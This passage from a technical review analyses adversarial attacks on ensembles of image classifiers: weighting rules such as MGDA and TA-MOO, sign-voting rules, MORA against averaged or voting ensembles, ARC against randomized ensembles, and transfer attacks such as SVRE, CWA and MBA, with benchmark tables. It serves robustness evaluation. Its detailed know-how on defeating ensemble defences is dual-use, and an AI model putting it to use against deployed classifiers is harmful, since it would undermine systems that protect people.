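| VGG16 | 4.29 | 0.17 | 46.83% | 52.15% |
| GoogLeNet | 7.35 | 0.15 | 37.05% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet | 0.98 | 0.53 | 56.11% | 53.40% |

EfficientNet had the smallest gradients, so MGDA gave it more than half the weight and fooled it most often, but this weakened the attack on the other three networks. In a typical run, all four losses rose for the first ten or so steps, then EfficientNet's kept rising while the other three fell. TA-MOO reduced the gap between the easiest and hardest networks to fool from 19 points to 4.

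When Bui and colleagues attacked four ResNet18 networks instead, the gradients were closer in length, and MGDA did better than equal weights, reaching 32.50% compared with 28.17%. TA-MOO reached 41.01%. On the mixed set, the best of several choices of starting weights raised MGDA's joint success rate only to 29.53%.

The appendix on dominating tasks partly attributes the domination to the weight solver, which can't handle cases where one gradient should get all the weight. But a better solver might make the domination worse. Given the reported average lengths and cosines, EfficientNet's gradient is the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, so an exact solution would give that network a weight of 1 instead of 0.53. Averages can hide differences between images, but these suggest that the objective is a bigger problem than the solver.

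An easily fooled model can weaken an attack that weights all models equally. In a test on ImageNet with three robust networks, an untargeted attack with equal weights fooled all three on 48.58% of the images. Replacing one of them with an undefended network, which is easier to fool, lowered the success rate to 34.24%. TA-MOO raised it to 49.46%. In the matching targeted attack, TA-MOO raised the rate by less than half a percentage point. If these attacks used cross-entropy, as seems likely, the difference between the two improvements fits the earlier finding that fooled models gain influence only under an untargeted loss.

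### Letting each model vote with signs

Another way to stop one model from dominating is to ignore the sizes of the gradient entries. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, noticed that one network's gradient could almost completely determine the sign of the average, so they took the signs before combining the models. They proposed two rules:

- Unanimous gradient direction (U-GD) changes a coordinate only if all the models' gradients have the same sign there.
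- Average gradient direction (A-GD) averages the signs and moves each coordinate the way most models favour.

The table applies these rules to three models, with invented margin gradients. A positive entry means that the model wants the coordinate lowered.

| Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of gradients | A-GD | U-GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 1 | 1 | raise | lower | leave |
| −2 | −1 | −3 | raise | raise | raise |
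| 8 | −0.01 | −0.01 | lower | raise | leave |

The average of the gradients points the same way as model A's gradient in every row. In the first row, A-GD moves in the direction given by B and C instead. In the third, it raises A's margin by 8 units per unit of movement while gaining almost nothing against B and C. This happens because A-GD discards gradient sizes, so a model that is barely sensitive to a coordinate counts as much as one that depends on it.

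Ravikumar and colleagues tested the rules on sets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers, some of which rounded their inputs to one or two bits per colour value. A-GD's success rate was up to 1.56 times that of averaging the gradients. Its advantage was largest at small budgets, such as an ε of 0.01, and the other attacks came close at about 0.03 and above. However, the researchers counted an attack as successful if it changed the set's majority vote, so these results don't show how often one input fooled every model. A-GD is also better suited to changing the majority vote than to fooling every model, because four easy models can keep outvoting one hard model even after the attack has fooled them.

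U-GD became less effective as the number of models grew. If the gradient signs were independent coin flips, two models would agree on half the coordinates, but all five models in a group would agree on only one in sixteen, and the attack would leave the rest of its budget unused. Real gradients agree more often, but their agreement also falls as models are added. The printed formula for U-GD multiplies two signs and so loses the direction, which makes the written description a better guide for implementation.

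With two models, A-GD and U-GD are the same, because any disagreement in sign is a tie. In the two-model example, the signs disagree on both coordinates, so an attack using either rule never leaves (0, 0), even though moving along (0.2, 0.4) would help against both models. Dividing each gradient by its length is a milder fix, because it stops a model with large gradients from dominating but preserves which coordinates most affect each model's loss.

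### What the directions add, and what they cost

Bui and colleagues also tried PCGrad and CAGrad on the mixed set of CIFAR-10 networks. PCGrad fooled all four networks on 28.25% of the images, almost exactly the same as equal weights. This is unsurprising because, as *GDOD* (2023) notes, PCGrad does nothing when the gradients already agree. CAGrad, from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), looks for the step that most helps the worst-off task while staying close to the average gradient. It fooled all four on 30.23%.

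Min-max, which uses only the loss values, reached 35.75% on the same set. TA-MOO did better than all of them, but only after Bui and colleagues added information about which models were wrong. In this test, information about the margins helped more than information about the gradient directions.

Gradient directions could matter more when the models have less in common. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that an attack on a set of very different models transferred less well than one based on a single model, and attributes this to conflicting gradients. It also argues that methods that discard the conflicting parts lose useful information. *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) questions whether pixel-level gradient adjustments can resolve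 deep differences between models, and cautions that PCGrad and MGDA add computation to each of an attack's dozens of steps.

These methods should add little computation when there are only a few classifiers. In multi-task learning, computing a separate gradient for each task takes several backward passes through the shared network, though *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* (2024) offers an approximation that needs only one. Separate models share no network, so even a plain sum of their losses needs a backward pass through each model. With four models, MGDA adds ten dot products, counting each gradient with itself, and a small optimization problem over four weights. PCGrad adds a few projections, and A-GD only adds up signs.

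Bui and colleagues measured 640 milliseconds per image for equal weights, 1,540 for min-max, 1,770 for MGDA and 1,960 for TA-MOO. Much of the difference probably comes from the implementation, because they hadn't optimised their code and min-max ran faster than equal weights in one of their other tests. But they compared the rules at the same number of steps rather than the same running time. In the time that TA-MOO took, their equal-weight attack could have run three times from different random starts, and they didn't test how much this would narrow the gap in results.

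An evaluator who already computes the gradients separately can measure their lengths and the cosines between them with almost no extra computation. These measurements should leave out any coordinates that the ball prevents from moving. If the cosines are mostly positive but the lengths differ widely, normalising the gradients and giving less weight to models that are already fooled is probably enough. If many of the cosines are negative, MGDA or PCGrad is worth trying. In either case, it is worth checking whether the sign step still lowers the margins of the models that are not yet fooled.

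## Attacks on an ensemble's combined or randomly chosen answer

Rules such as ELU, which give less weight to models that are already fooled, are meant for attacks that have to fool every model. They can fail against an ensemble that merges its members' outputs into one answer, because a single badly wrong member may be enough to make that answer wrong.

In this constructed example, three models, A, B and C, each choose between two classes, and the ensemble averages their logits. The attacker controls one number, u, between −1 and 1. The margins are 1 − 7u for A and 1 + 0.5u for both B and C. All three models are correct at u = 0, and B and C stay correct for every allowed u. The ensemble's margin is the average of the three margins, 1 − 2u, so the ensemble is wrong whenever u is above 0.5. The table shows where each objective is lowest.

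| Objective | u | Margin of A | Margin of B and C | Ensemble's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | −6 | 1.5 | −1 (wrong) |
| ELU | 0.42 | −1.95 | 1.21 | 0.16 (correct) |
| Hinge | 0.14 | 0 | 1.07 | 0.71 (correct) |
| Largest margin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (correct) |

Only minimising the plain sum of the margins fools the ensemble. The sum was a poor objective for fooling all three models at once, but here it is exactly three times the ensemble's margin. With ELU, A's gradient shrinks until the gradients from B and C balance it, and the hinge loss ignores A as soon as A misclassifies the input. Minimising the largest margin doesn't move the input, since any change to u raises at least one margin above 1.

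If the three models instead take a majority vote, A's margin of −6 counts as one wrong vote, and the ensemble stays correct for every u. The attacker needs two wrong members, so pushing A further doesn't help, and discounting it makes sense again. Unlike in joint fooling, the attack can ignore the hardest member. With more than two classes, enough of the wrong votes must also go to the same class to outnumber those for the true class. If five of eight members are wrong but choose five different classes, the true class still wins with three votes.

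### How probabilities and votes hide gradients

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, studied three ways a defence can combine its members: averaging their probabilities, counting their votes or averaging their logits. An ensemble can be vulnerable under one of these methods but not another. At u = 1 in the example, A gives the true class a probability of 0.002 and the others each give it 0.82, so the average is 0.55 and the ensemble classifies the input correctly. No other u brings the average below 0.53.

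Averaging probabilities can also hide a real weakness because, as shown earlier, it gives confidently correct members very little weight in the gradient. Voting is worse, since a small change to the input usually changes no vote, so the gradient is zero. Yu and colleagues soften each vote by dividing the member's logits by a temperature of 0.1 before applying softmax. With two classes, a margin of 0.5 then gives a probability of 0.993, close to a full vote. The softened vote has a gradient, but it weights members very unevenly. A member with a margin of 0.1 gets over 4,000 times the weight of one with a margin of 1, and at a margin of 11, single-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero.

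### How MORA weights the members

MORA (model-reweighing attack) avoids these flat regions by using the members' logits as well as the ensemble's output. It weights each member by how much the ensemble's margin changes when that member's margin changes. The attack can then concentrate on the members that, if fooled, would most change the ensemble's answer.

Suppose there are K members. For one of them, divide the logits by a temperature τ and apply softmax. Write s_y for the resulting probability of the true class and s_r for that of its strongest rival. While the member is correct, its weight is

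w = s_r(1 + s_y − s_r) / (τK)

and once it is wrong, its weight is 0. The formula gives the rate at which s_y − s_r falls as the rival's logit rises, divided by K because the ensemble takes an average.

If two correct members have logits of (2, 1, 0) and (6, 1, 0), with the true class first, then τ = 1 gives them weights of 0.348 and 0.013, omitting the shared factor 1/K. The less confident member gets about 26 times as much weight. But Yu and colleagues set τ to 5 for averaged probabilities and 10 for votes, and use 0.1 only to soften the votes themselves. With τ = 5, the two weights differ by only 16%. In practice, the rule is therefore close to weighting all correct members equally and giving fooled members no weight.

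For averaged logits, a member's weight is 1 while it is correct and 0 once it is wrong. This doesn't match the idea behind the method, since the average depends on a fooled member's logits as much as on a correct member's. In the three-model example, an attack that used only these weights would stop pushing A at u = 0.14, as the hinge does.

MORA limits this problem by mixing two sets of logits:

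z = β · norm(Σ wₖ lₖ) + (1 − β) · norm(l_E)

Here lₖ is the logits of member k, l_E is the ensemble's output, and β is a number from 0 to 1. The attack maximises the cross-entropy of softmax(z). The function norm divides a vector by its own margin, or returns zeros if that margin isn't positive. The attack treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. Each nonzero part therefore has a margin of exactly 1, so the cross-entropy doesn't flatten out when the ensemble is confident. At β = 0, the attack uses only the ensemble's output, which succeeds in the three-model example.

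The full attack starts from a random point in the ball and repeats these steps:

1. Compute every member's logits and the ensemble's output, and stop if the ensemble is wrong.
2. Compute the weights and the sign of the gradient of the mixed loss.
3. Take a step of size ε(1 + cos(iπ/I)), where i is the current iteration, counted from 0, and I is the total.
4. Add three quarters of this new move to a quarter of the previous one, and project the result back onto the ball.

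The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole ball, falls to ε halfway through, and ends close to zero. The standard version runs up to 100 iterations for each of five values of β, from 0 to 1. A multi-target version adds 100 iterations for each of the nine wrong classes, with β at 0.5.

### Results on four defences

Yu and colleagues tested four defences meant to stop one perturbation from fooling many members. ADP encourages the members to give different scores to the wrong classes, while GAL pushes their gradients in different directions. TRS does the same as GAL and also makes the loss smoother. Dverge trains each member on adversarial examples made from the others. The table shows how often ensembles that average probabilities still classified attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at an ε of 0.01. The column heads give the maximum number of iterations.

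| Defence and members | Original test | PGD (500) | Carlini–Wagner (500) | AutoAttack (4,900) | MORA (500) | Multi-target MORA (1,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 | 29.12% | 5.98% | 7.72% | 0.98% | 0.59% | 0.34% |
| ADP, 8 | 20.20% | 9.22% | 9.59% | 3.94% | 1.70% | 1.32% |
| GAL, 3 | 19.48% | 8.13% | 11.57% | 0.85% | 0.67% | 0.51% |
| GAL, 8 | 56.31% | 53.39% | 52.56% | 37.46% | 28.71% | 27.44% |
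| Dverge, 3 | 47.42% | 44.49% | 40.17% | 30.58% | 25.77% | 25.26% |
| Dverge, 8 | 59.63% | 59.13% | 58.25% | 56.71% | 55.68% | 55.57% |
| TRS, 3 | 19.71% | 14.01% | 10.87% | 8.46% | 8.11% | 7.60% |
| TRS, 8 | 23.64% | 18.02% | 17.59% | 16.51% | 15.90% | 15.64% |

MORA beats AutoAttack in every row with about a tenth of the iterations, although the gap is often small. The advantage mostly disappears with averaged logits, which don't hide gradients. Against eight GAL members combined this way, accuracy was 30.89% under AutoAttack, 31.52% under MORA and 30.66% under MORA's multi-target version.

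These budgets are small, as 0.01 is about a third of the 8/255 that evaluators usually allow on CIFAR-10. At 0.02, multi-target MORA reduced accuracy to 2% or less in 27 of the 36 combinations of defence, ensemble size and voting or averaging rule, and to 0% in 12 of them. The main exception was Dverge with eight members, which kept 11% accuracy with votes, 17% with averaged probabilities and 23% with averaged logits. At 0.03, every ensemble's accuracy was below 5%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy at 0.01 was below 1% with all three ways of combining members, but this result comes from a single three-member defence, PDD+DEG.

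### Which parts of MORA matter

To measure each part's contribution, Yu and colleagues started with PGD and added the components one at a time. Here are the accuracies for the eight-member GAL ensemble:

| Component added | Probabilities | Votes | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PGD with five restarts) | 54.60% | 51.37% | 54.64% |
| Momentum | 53.39% | 49.56% | 53.67% |
| Stopping at the first success | 50.53% | 44.92% | 50.68% |
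| Cosine step sizes | 37.17% | 29.36% | 31.37% |
| Members' logits, with several values of β | 30.51% | 27.90% | 31.25% |
| Normalisation | 29.71% | 29.27% | 31.28% |
| Adaptive weights | 28.50% | 21.62% | 31.57% |
| Multiple targets | 27.44% | 20.16% | 30.66% |

The step sizes help the attack most, lowering the ensemble's accuracy by 13 to 19 points. The adaptive weights, which give the attack its name, lower it by 8 points when the members vote and by 1 point when their probabilities are averaged, but have no effect when their logits are averaged. For three Dverge members with averaged probabilities, however, using the members' logits lowered the accuracy by almost 10 points, compared with 2 for the step sizes and less than 2 for the weights.

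Normalisation made the attack worse on 9 of the 12 voting ensembles, though sometimes only slightly. Each row builds on the previous one, so normalisation might still help when combined with the weights. But an evaluator could probably get most of MORA's benefit by adding large early steps and the members' own logits to an existing attack.

### Which way of combining members is safest

Fooling an eight-member ensemble usually took only two wrong members if it averaged logits and three if it averaged probabilities, whereas fooling a vote takes at least half the members. Yet voting was the least robust option for most of the defences, and averaging logits was generally the most robust. One likely reason is that a vote ignores how confident the correct members are, so five members that are barely wrong can outvote three that are clearly right.

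A weak attack can make voting look more robust than averaging probabilities when it is less robust. In a test with an ε of 0.03, three adversarially trained Dverge members kept 55% accuracy against PGD when they voted and 45% when they averaged probabilities. Multi-target MORA reduced accuracy to 38% with voting and 43% with averaging. An earlier paper, *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020), combined three defences by majority vote and picked one member's prediction at random when there was no majority.

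Adding members doesn't always improve robustness either. Going from three adversarially trained Dverge members to eight lowered accuracy under multi-target MORA from 42.65% to 39.35% with averaged probabilities, though accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 83.78% to 86.69%. *Strength in Numbers*, however, found that adversarially training an ensemble as one model gave more robustness than training a single network about as large as the whole ensemble. Its attacks targeted the averaged prediction without using the members' logits separately, so they may have missed some weaknesses.

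### Newer ensemble defences

Researchers keep proposing defences based on diversity. *Learning from Peers* (2025) trains the members collaboratively and groups its method with ADP, GAL, TRS and Dverge. *Two is Better than One* (2025) prunes one network in several ways and uses a diversity score to select a small set of the results. The score is 1 when the other members are likely to resist an attack even if one fails, and 0 when they fail together. It is calculated from how often each member's defence fails, so a weak attack would inflate it.

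Some newer systems again require an attack to fool all members jointly. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for object detection in self-driving cars, keeps an object if any member detects it, so an attacker has to fool every member to make a pedestrian disappear. The discounting rules from the earlier sections therefore apply. Using two kinds of diversity together reduced the attack's success rate to 19.5%, compared with 49.8% and 61.3% for each kind alone, but it also reduced detection accuracy to 0.424, compared with 0.476 and 0.544.

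Results outside image recognition also call for caution. *CARE* (2024) tested ensembles of security classifiers and found only a slight advantage over single models in some cases. Two of its attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against every ensemble except one made of deep networks. The ensembles did even worse against attacks adapted to them. When judging any new defence, it is useful to check whether the attack used the members' own logits and targeted the rule the defence uses to combine them.

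### Ensembles that pick a member at random

When a defence draws one member at random for each query, the attacker tries to maximise the chance that this member is wrong. The usual attack is PGD on the expected loss, which weights each member's cross-entropy by its selection probability. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, call this adaptive PGD and show that it can miss perturbations that would work.

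For two-class linear members, the gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so each step is the same as in an attack on a single averaged classifier, which may not be in the ensemble. If the gradients cancel, the search doesn't move. A random start can fix that, but it can't help when the highest expected loss lies at a point that no member misclassifies, which may happen.

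Here is a constructed example with two equally likely members. The attacker controls a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the margins are

m₁ = 1 − a + 0.1b

m₂ = 1 − 0.9b

| Point (a, b) | m₁ | m₂ | Total cross-entropy | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.29 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.88 | 1/2 |

No allowed input fools the second member, but the loss still rises as the input nears that member's decision boundary. A search from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), where both members are correct. Restarts that keep the point with the highest loss make this outcome more likely. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw a similar effect when a random start and ten restarts raised the measured accuracy from 61.10% to 62.95%.

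### How ARC attacks the members in turn

Their alternative, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), never averages the gradients. It starts with no perturbation and works as follows:

1. Order the members by selection probability, with the most likely first.
2. For the current member, approximate the network as linear and find the nearest boundary with another class. In the ball used here, the distance to a boundary is the gap between the two classes' logits divided by the sum of the absolute entries of that gap's gradient.
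3. Move towards the boundary. If it is within reach, choose the move so that it would fool a linear member despite the perturbation built up so far.
4. Calculate the ensemble's expected accuracy at the new point, and keep the move only if this hasn't risen.
5. Continue with the next member, and repeat the whole pass a set number of times.

In the example, ARC moves straight to (1, −1), which fools the first member. Step 4 would reject any later move against the second member that undid this gain, a check the earlier hinge attack lacked.

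Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC always finds a perturbation that fools at least one member of an ensemble, if one exists, when the members are two-class linear classifiers that all start out correct. The perturbation it finds may not be the one that fools the most members, and the guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

They mainly tested pairs of networks from boosted adversarial training, a defence by Pinot and colleagues that trains the first network on its own adversarial examples and the second on those made against the first. The table shows accuracies for networks trained and attacked with changes of at most ε to each coordinate. ε was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

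| Dataset | First network alone, PGD | First network alone, ARC | Random pair, adaptive PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under adaptive PGD, the random pair appears 11 to 15 points more robust than the first network alone, but almost all of that advantage disappears under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the pairs are more vulnerable than single networks, but they attack the pair with ARC and the single network with PGD. When ARC is used on both, the pair is only 1 to 2 points worse on three of the datasets and 3 points better on SVHN. The evidence that random selection adds little robustness is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces robustness.

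The second network in these pairs was a weak member, since PGD aimed at it reduced its accuracy to zero. In a more balanced test, Dbouk and Shanbhag drew one of three Dverge networks with equal probability. With an ε of 8/255, the accuracy was 43.36% under adaptive PGD and 14.88% under ARC. If at least one network classifies an image correctly, the random draw has at least a one-in-three chance of being right. ARC must therefore have fooled all three networks on at least 55% of the images, even though it was not designed to minimise the largest margin.

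When they instead trained up to eight networks independently on adversarial examples, ARC and adaptive PGD gave closer results, but choosing randomly among all eight networks improved robustness by less than 3 points over a single network.

ARC visits an ensemble's members in a fixed order, which gives some members an advantage over others. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), therefore introduced ARC-R, which visits them in random order. It reports that ARC-R was a stronger attack than ARC and adapted versions of PGD, FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 ensembles with equal selection probabilities.

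## Attacks meant to carry over to unseen models

A transfer attack uses known models, usually called surrogates, as stand-ins for an unseen one. An input that barely fools every surrogate fully succeeds at joint fooling, but it may not change the unseen model's answer.

### How far past the boundary

Suppose three surrogates and an unseen model each start with a margin of 5, and the unseen model's margin falls only 60% as much as the surrogates' margins. To bring the unseen model's margin to zero, the attack must lower each surrogate's margin by 5/0.6, or about 8.3, which leaves each surrogate wrong with a margin of about -3.3.

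Which surrogates an attack should focus on depends on what the unseen model resembles. It might behave like the average of the three surrogates, or like just one of them, without the attacker knowing which one. The table compares three invented inputs.

| Input | Surrogates' margins | Unseen margin if it follows the average | Chance of an error if it resembles one surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely fooled | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 1.94 (correct) | 0 |
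| Lopsided | −16, 1, 1 | −0.8 (wrong) | 1/3 |
| Deep and balanced | −4, −4, −4 | −0.4 (wrong) | 1 |

If the unseen model behaves like the average of the surrogates, the plain sum of margins is the right objective, and it ranks the input with uneven margins higher. Balancing the margins across surrogates matters much more if the unseen model resembles just one of them. In both cases, an attack that stops as soon as it fools every surrogate stops too early.

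This changes the comparison between regulator functions. The hinge has no gradient once every surrogate is wrong, so the search stops there. ELU's gradient shrinks but doesn't vanish, and a sign-based step ignores the gradient's overall size. The attack therefore keeps updating the input, with most of the weight on the surrogate that is least wrong, which suits the second case.

### Losses that keep pushing

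The best-known argument for running more iterations comes from targeted attacks. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found that simple targeted attacks transfer surprisingly well, and that earlier work had missed this mainly because it used too few iterations. They replaced the cross-entropy with the logit loss, the negative of the target class's logit. The slope of this loss with respect to that logit is the same at any level of model confidence.

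The cross-entropy behaves differently. Write l_t for the target's logit and qᵢ for the probability of class i. *S⁴ST* (2024) gives a formula for the gradient that amounts to

−(1 − q_t)∇l_t + Σ qᵢ∇lᵢ

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every term shrinks towards zero as q_t approaches 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that the gap between the target's logit and the others soon stops growing under this loss, so more iterations no longer improve transfer. In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), a standard cross-entropy attack had converged after 20 iterations.

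A shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation, because a sign-based attack on one model doesn't depend on the gradient's size. Rounding may also contribute, since in single-precision arithmetic q_t becomes exactly 1 once the other classes' combined probability falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the term that raises the target's logit disappears. The gradient's size does matter when losses are averaged over several surrogates, because models that already give the target a high probability contribute little to the combined gradient, as shown earlier. The logit loss preserves their contribution, which may help or hurt the attack.

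An untargeted cross-entropy loss doesn't need this fix because, as shown earlier, its gradient grows as a model becomes more wrong. That growth was a flaw when the goal was to fool all the models at once, but here it helps the attack keep making progress.

More computation doesn't always help an attack transfer, though. When Xiong and colleagues increased the number of gradient computations in an untargeted attack on averaged logits, its success on unseen models slowly fell. This is probably because an untargeted attack crosses the surrogates' decision boundaries within a few steps, and the remaining steps fit the perturbation to details that only those models share. A targeted attack takes more steps to reach that point.

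### What SVRE changes

Xiong and colleagues proposed stochastic variance reduced ensemble (SVRE) attacks to reduce this overfitting. They reasoned that, because the gradients of different ImageNet networks on the same image can be almost unrelated, the average gradient may be a poor guide to any other model.

Each iteration of SVRE first computes the combined gradient ḡ at the current input x. A copy of the input, z, then takes a series of trial steps. At each one, the attack draws a surrogate k at random and uses

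∇Lₖ(z) − ∇Lₖ(x) + ḡ(x)

where Lₖ is the loss that the attack minimises on that surrogate. The first term alone would swing with every draw. Subtracting the same model's gradient at x removes most of that swing, and adding ḡ puts the average back. When ḡ is the mean of the surrogates' gradients, the expected value of the whole expression is the mean gradient at z. After the trial steps, the attack returns to x and moves it once, using the gradients accumulated along the way.

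This reduces the variance from one draw to the next, but it doesn't balance the models. If the margins are linear, as in the earlier two-model example, the first two terms cancel exactly and every trial step follows ḡ. SVRE applied to the plain sum of margins would then end at the same bad point, (3, 0). Any advantage it has must come from curvature, which it can use because the trial steps measure gradients further along the path. With the paper's settings, 16 trial steps of 1.6 pixel units add up to 25.6, more than the budget of 16, so the look-ahead can reach the edge of the ball.

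In the original experiments, SVRE transferred better than averaged logits. With I-FGSM as the base attack, both methods fooled each of four surrogates on more than 99% of the images. On three unseen networks trained to resist adversarial examples, the average success rate was 22.4% for averaged logits and 34.1% for SVRE. Success on the surrogates is therefore a poor predictor of transfer. With the four other base attacks, SVRE's lead ranged from 3 to 17 percentage points and was smallest with the strongest attack.

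SVRE needed nine times as many gradient computations per iteration as the plain attack. The plain attack still did worse when given a matching number, so extra computation can't be the only cause of SVRE's advantage. But Xiong and colleagues varied the number and size of the trial steps, not the correction term, so the benefit could come from looking ahead rather than reducing variance.

### Contributions, flatness and learned weights

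AdaEA, from *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023), weights each surrogate by its estimated contribution to an attack that transfers, then filters the combined gradient to suppress the parts on which the surrogates disagree. The paper reports an average improvement of more than 15% over SVRE on CIFAR-10. The filter resembles the unanimous vote described earlier and carries a similar risk. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the filter makes the direction steadier but reduces diversity among the models.

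The common weakness attack (CWA), from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), looks for a point that is nearly optimal against every surrogate and stays so if the optimum moves a little. A second-order approximation shows what this requires. Near the input pₖ where the attack's loss on surrogate k is lowest,

Lₖ(x) ≈ Lₖ(pₖ) + ½ (x − pₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (x − pₖ)

where Hₖ is the matrix of second derivatives. The second term is the price of using a shared input x instead of the best one for that surrogate. It is small if the loss is flat around pₖ or if the surrogates' best inputs lie close together. With one coordinate, best inputs at 1 and 3 and a shared input at 2, a second derivative of 4 makes the price 2 for each model, while a second derivative of 0.4 makes it 0.2. An unseen model whose best input lies somewhere nearby should benefit in the same way.

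CWA combines both aims in one update. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding flat regions, but replaces the second step with one that encourages the surrogates' gradients to point the same way. It therefore equalises gradient directions and curvature across the surrogates, rather than their losses as min-max does.

SMER, a 2024 method, perturbs the input using one surrogate at a time and learns the ensemble weights by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to a reward. Zou and colleagues say that SMER preserves the surrogates' diversity but does not smooth their gradients, and that AdaEA does the opposite.

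### The 2026 benchmark

Each of these methods outperformed its competitors in its own paper. Wang, Ge and colleagues (February 2026) provided a more useful test in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, which reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and reran them under shared settings. For untargeted attacks on several models, they used four convolutional networks as surrogates: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The test used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and 10 iterations, usually with the momentum version of I-FGSM as the base attack. The unseen models were four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and five defences.

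The published averages include the four surrogates, which nearly every attack fools almost every time. The averages in the table cover only the unseen models.

| Method | Four transformers | Five defences | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| SVRE | 54.2% | 49.2% | 51.4% |
| AdaEA | 54.1% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| CWA | 39.7% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| SMER | 55.3% | 48.7% | 51.7% |
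| MBA | 71.0% | 56.6% | 63.0% |

The review's results don't support its conclusion that equal-weight averaging is suboptimal and that methods with adaptive weights or regularised gradients outperform it. AdaEA is ahead of equal-weight averaging by 0.4 points, but SVRE and SMER are slightly behind, and CWA is 9 points behind. CWA also fooled ResNet-50, one of its surrogates, on only 87.1% of the images, so the shared settings may not have suited it.

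MBA (More Bayesian Attack) is the only method that clearly outperforms the others, and it changes the models rather than the rule for combining their losses. It fine-tunes a surrogate model to obtain a distribution over its weights, samples several versions of the network from that distribution, and uses their average loss to compute the attack.

In the targeted tests, plain averaging had a mean success rate of 26.2% over all 13 models, but 99% of that total came from the four convolutional networks, and its rate on each transformer was below 1%. AdaEA averaged 8.0%. It made Inception-v3 predict the target class on 78.2% of the images but VGG-16 on only 0.5%, which looks like one model dominating the attack, a problem adaptive weights should prevent. MBA averaged 40.5% over all the models and about 41% over the transformers. SVRE and AdaEA weren't designed for targeted attacks, so these figures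 are weak evidence of how targeted versions would perform.

The benchmark also gives mixed evidence for the logit loss. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and 300 iterations, the logit attack reached the target class on 57.2% of the images for ResNet-50 and on an average of 14.6% for the seven other undefended models. Po+Trip, an older objective, reached 100% and 6.4%. The logit loss therefore transferred better but did worse on the surrogate. However, 57.2% is strangely low for the surrogate itself, so an implementation detail may be partly responsible.

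Wang, Ge and colleagues warn about several ways to make a comparison unfair:

- Comparing a new way of combining models with, say, a new way of transforming images can mislead, because an attacker could use both.
- Newer pretrained weights for the ResNet family are more robust than older ones, so two papers may attack different networks under the same name.
- Some studies test perturbed images before saving them, but an attacker would usually have to save them in an ordinary image format.
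- Many recent attacks compute several gradients per iteration, so papers should report the cost.

The saving step matters most for inputs barely past the boundary. Rounding to an 8-bit image can move each pixel by up to half a unit on the 0–255 scale. For the 784-pixel network from the first section, with gradient entries that average 0.1 in absolute value, this could raise the margin by up to 0.15, enough for a model with a margin of −0.1 to classify the input correctly again.

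### Merging gradients from different parts of the image

Zou and colleagues' own method, NAMEA, builds on the observation that convolutional networks and transformers tend to rely on different parts of an image. When they masked the region that mattered most to ResNet-18, accuracy fell by up to 30% for convolutional networks but by no more than 10% for transformers.

NAMEA runs two series of trial steps per iteration, each drawing one surrogate at a time. The first uses the image as it is and produces a gradient g₁. The second covers the area that matters most to the drawn surrogate with random noise, which forces the gradient g₂ to come from the rest of the image. The attack then combines them as

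g = g₁ + g₂ ⊙ M

where M is 1 outside the last drawn surrogate's important area and 0 inside it, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. This balances regions of the image instead of models.

With I-FGSM as the base attack, NAMEA fooled nine transformers on 46.7% of the images on average, compared with 32.6% for SMER and 20.3% for plain averaging. On eight convolutional networks, the figures were 51.0%, 38.7% and 27.6%. But NAMEA also rescales gradients inside the networks, so these gains don't come only from how it merges them.

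The older rules in the same experiments are more informative here because the 2026 benchmark also includes them. The table shows their average success on transformers in both the experiments and the benchmark, using the momentum version of I-FGSM.

| Method | Zou and colleagues | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 39.3% | 54.4% |
| SVRE | 37.1% | 54.2% |
| AdaEA | 44.3% | 54.1% |
| CWA | 40.3% | 39.7% |
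| SMER | 48.4% | 55.3% |

SMER leads plain averaging by 9 points in one test and by less than 1 in the other. AdaEA's 5-point lead in the first test disappears in the second. The tests used different transformers, so their absolute scores aren't comparable, but the gaps between methods within each test should be. One plausible reason the gaps differ is that Zou and colleagues were concerned with surrogate sets that mix convolutional networks and transformers, while the benchmark's surrogates were all convolutional, and balancing models matters more when they have less in common.

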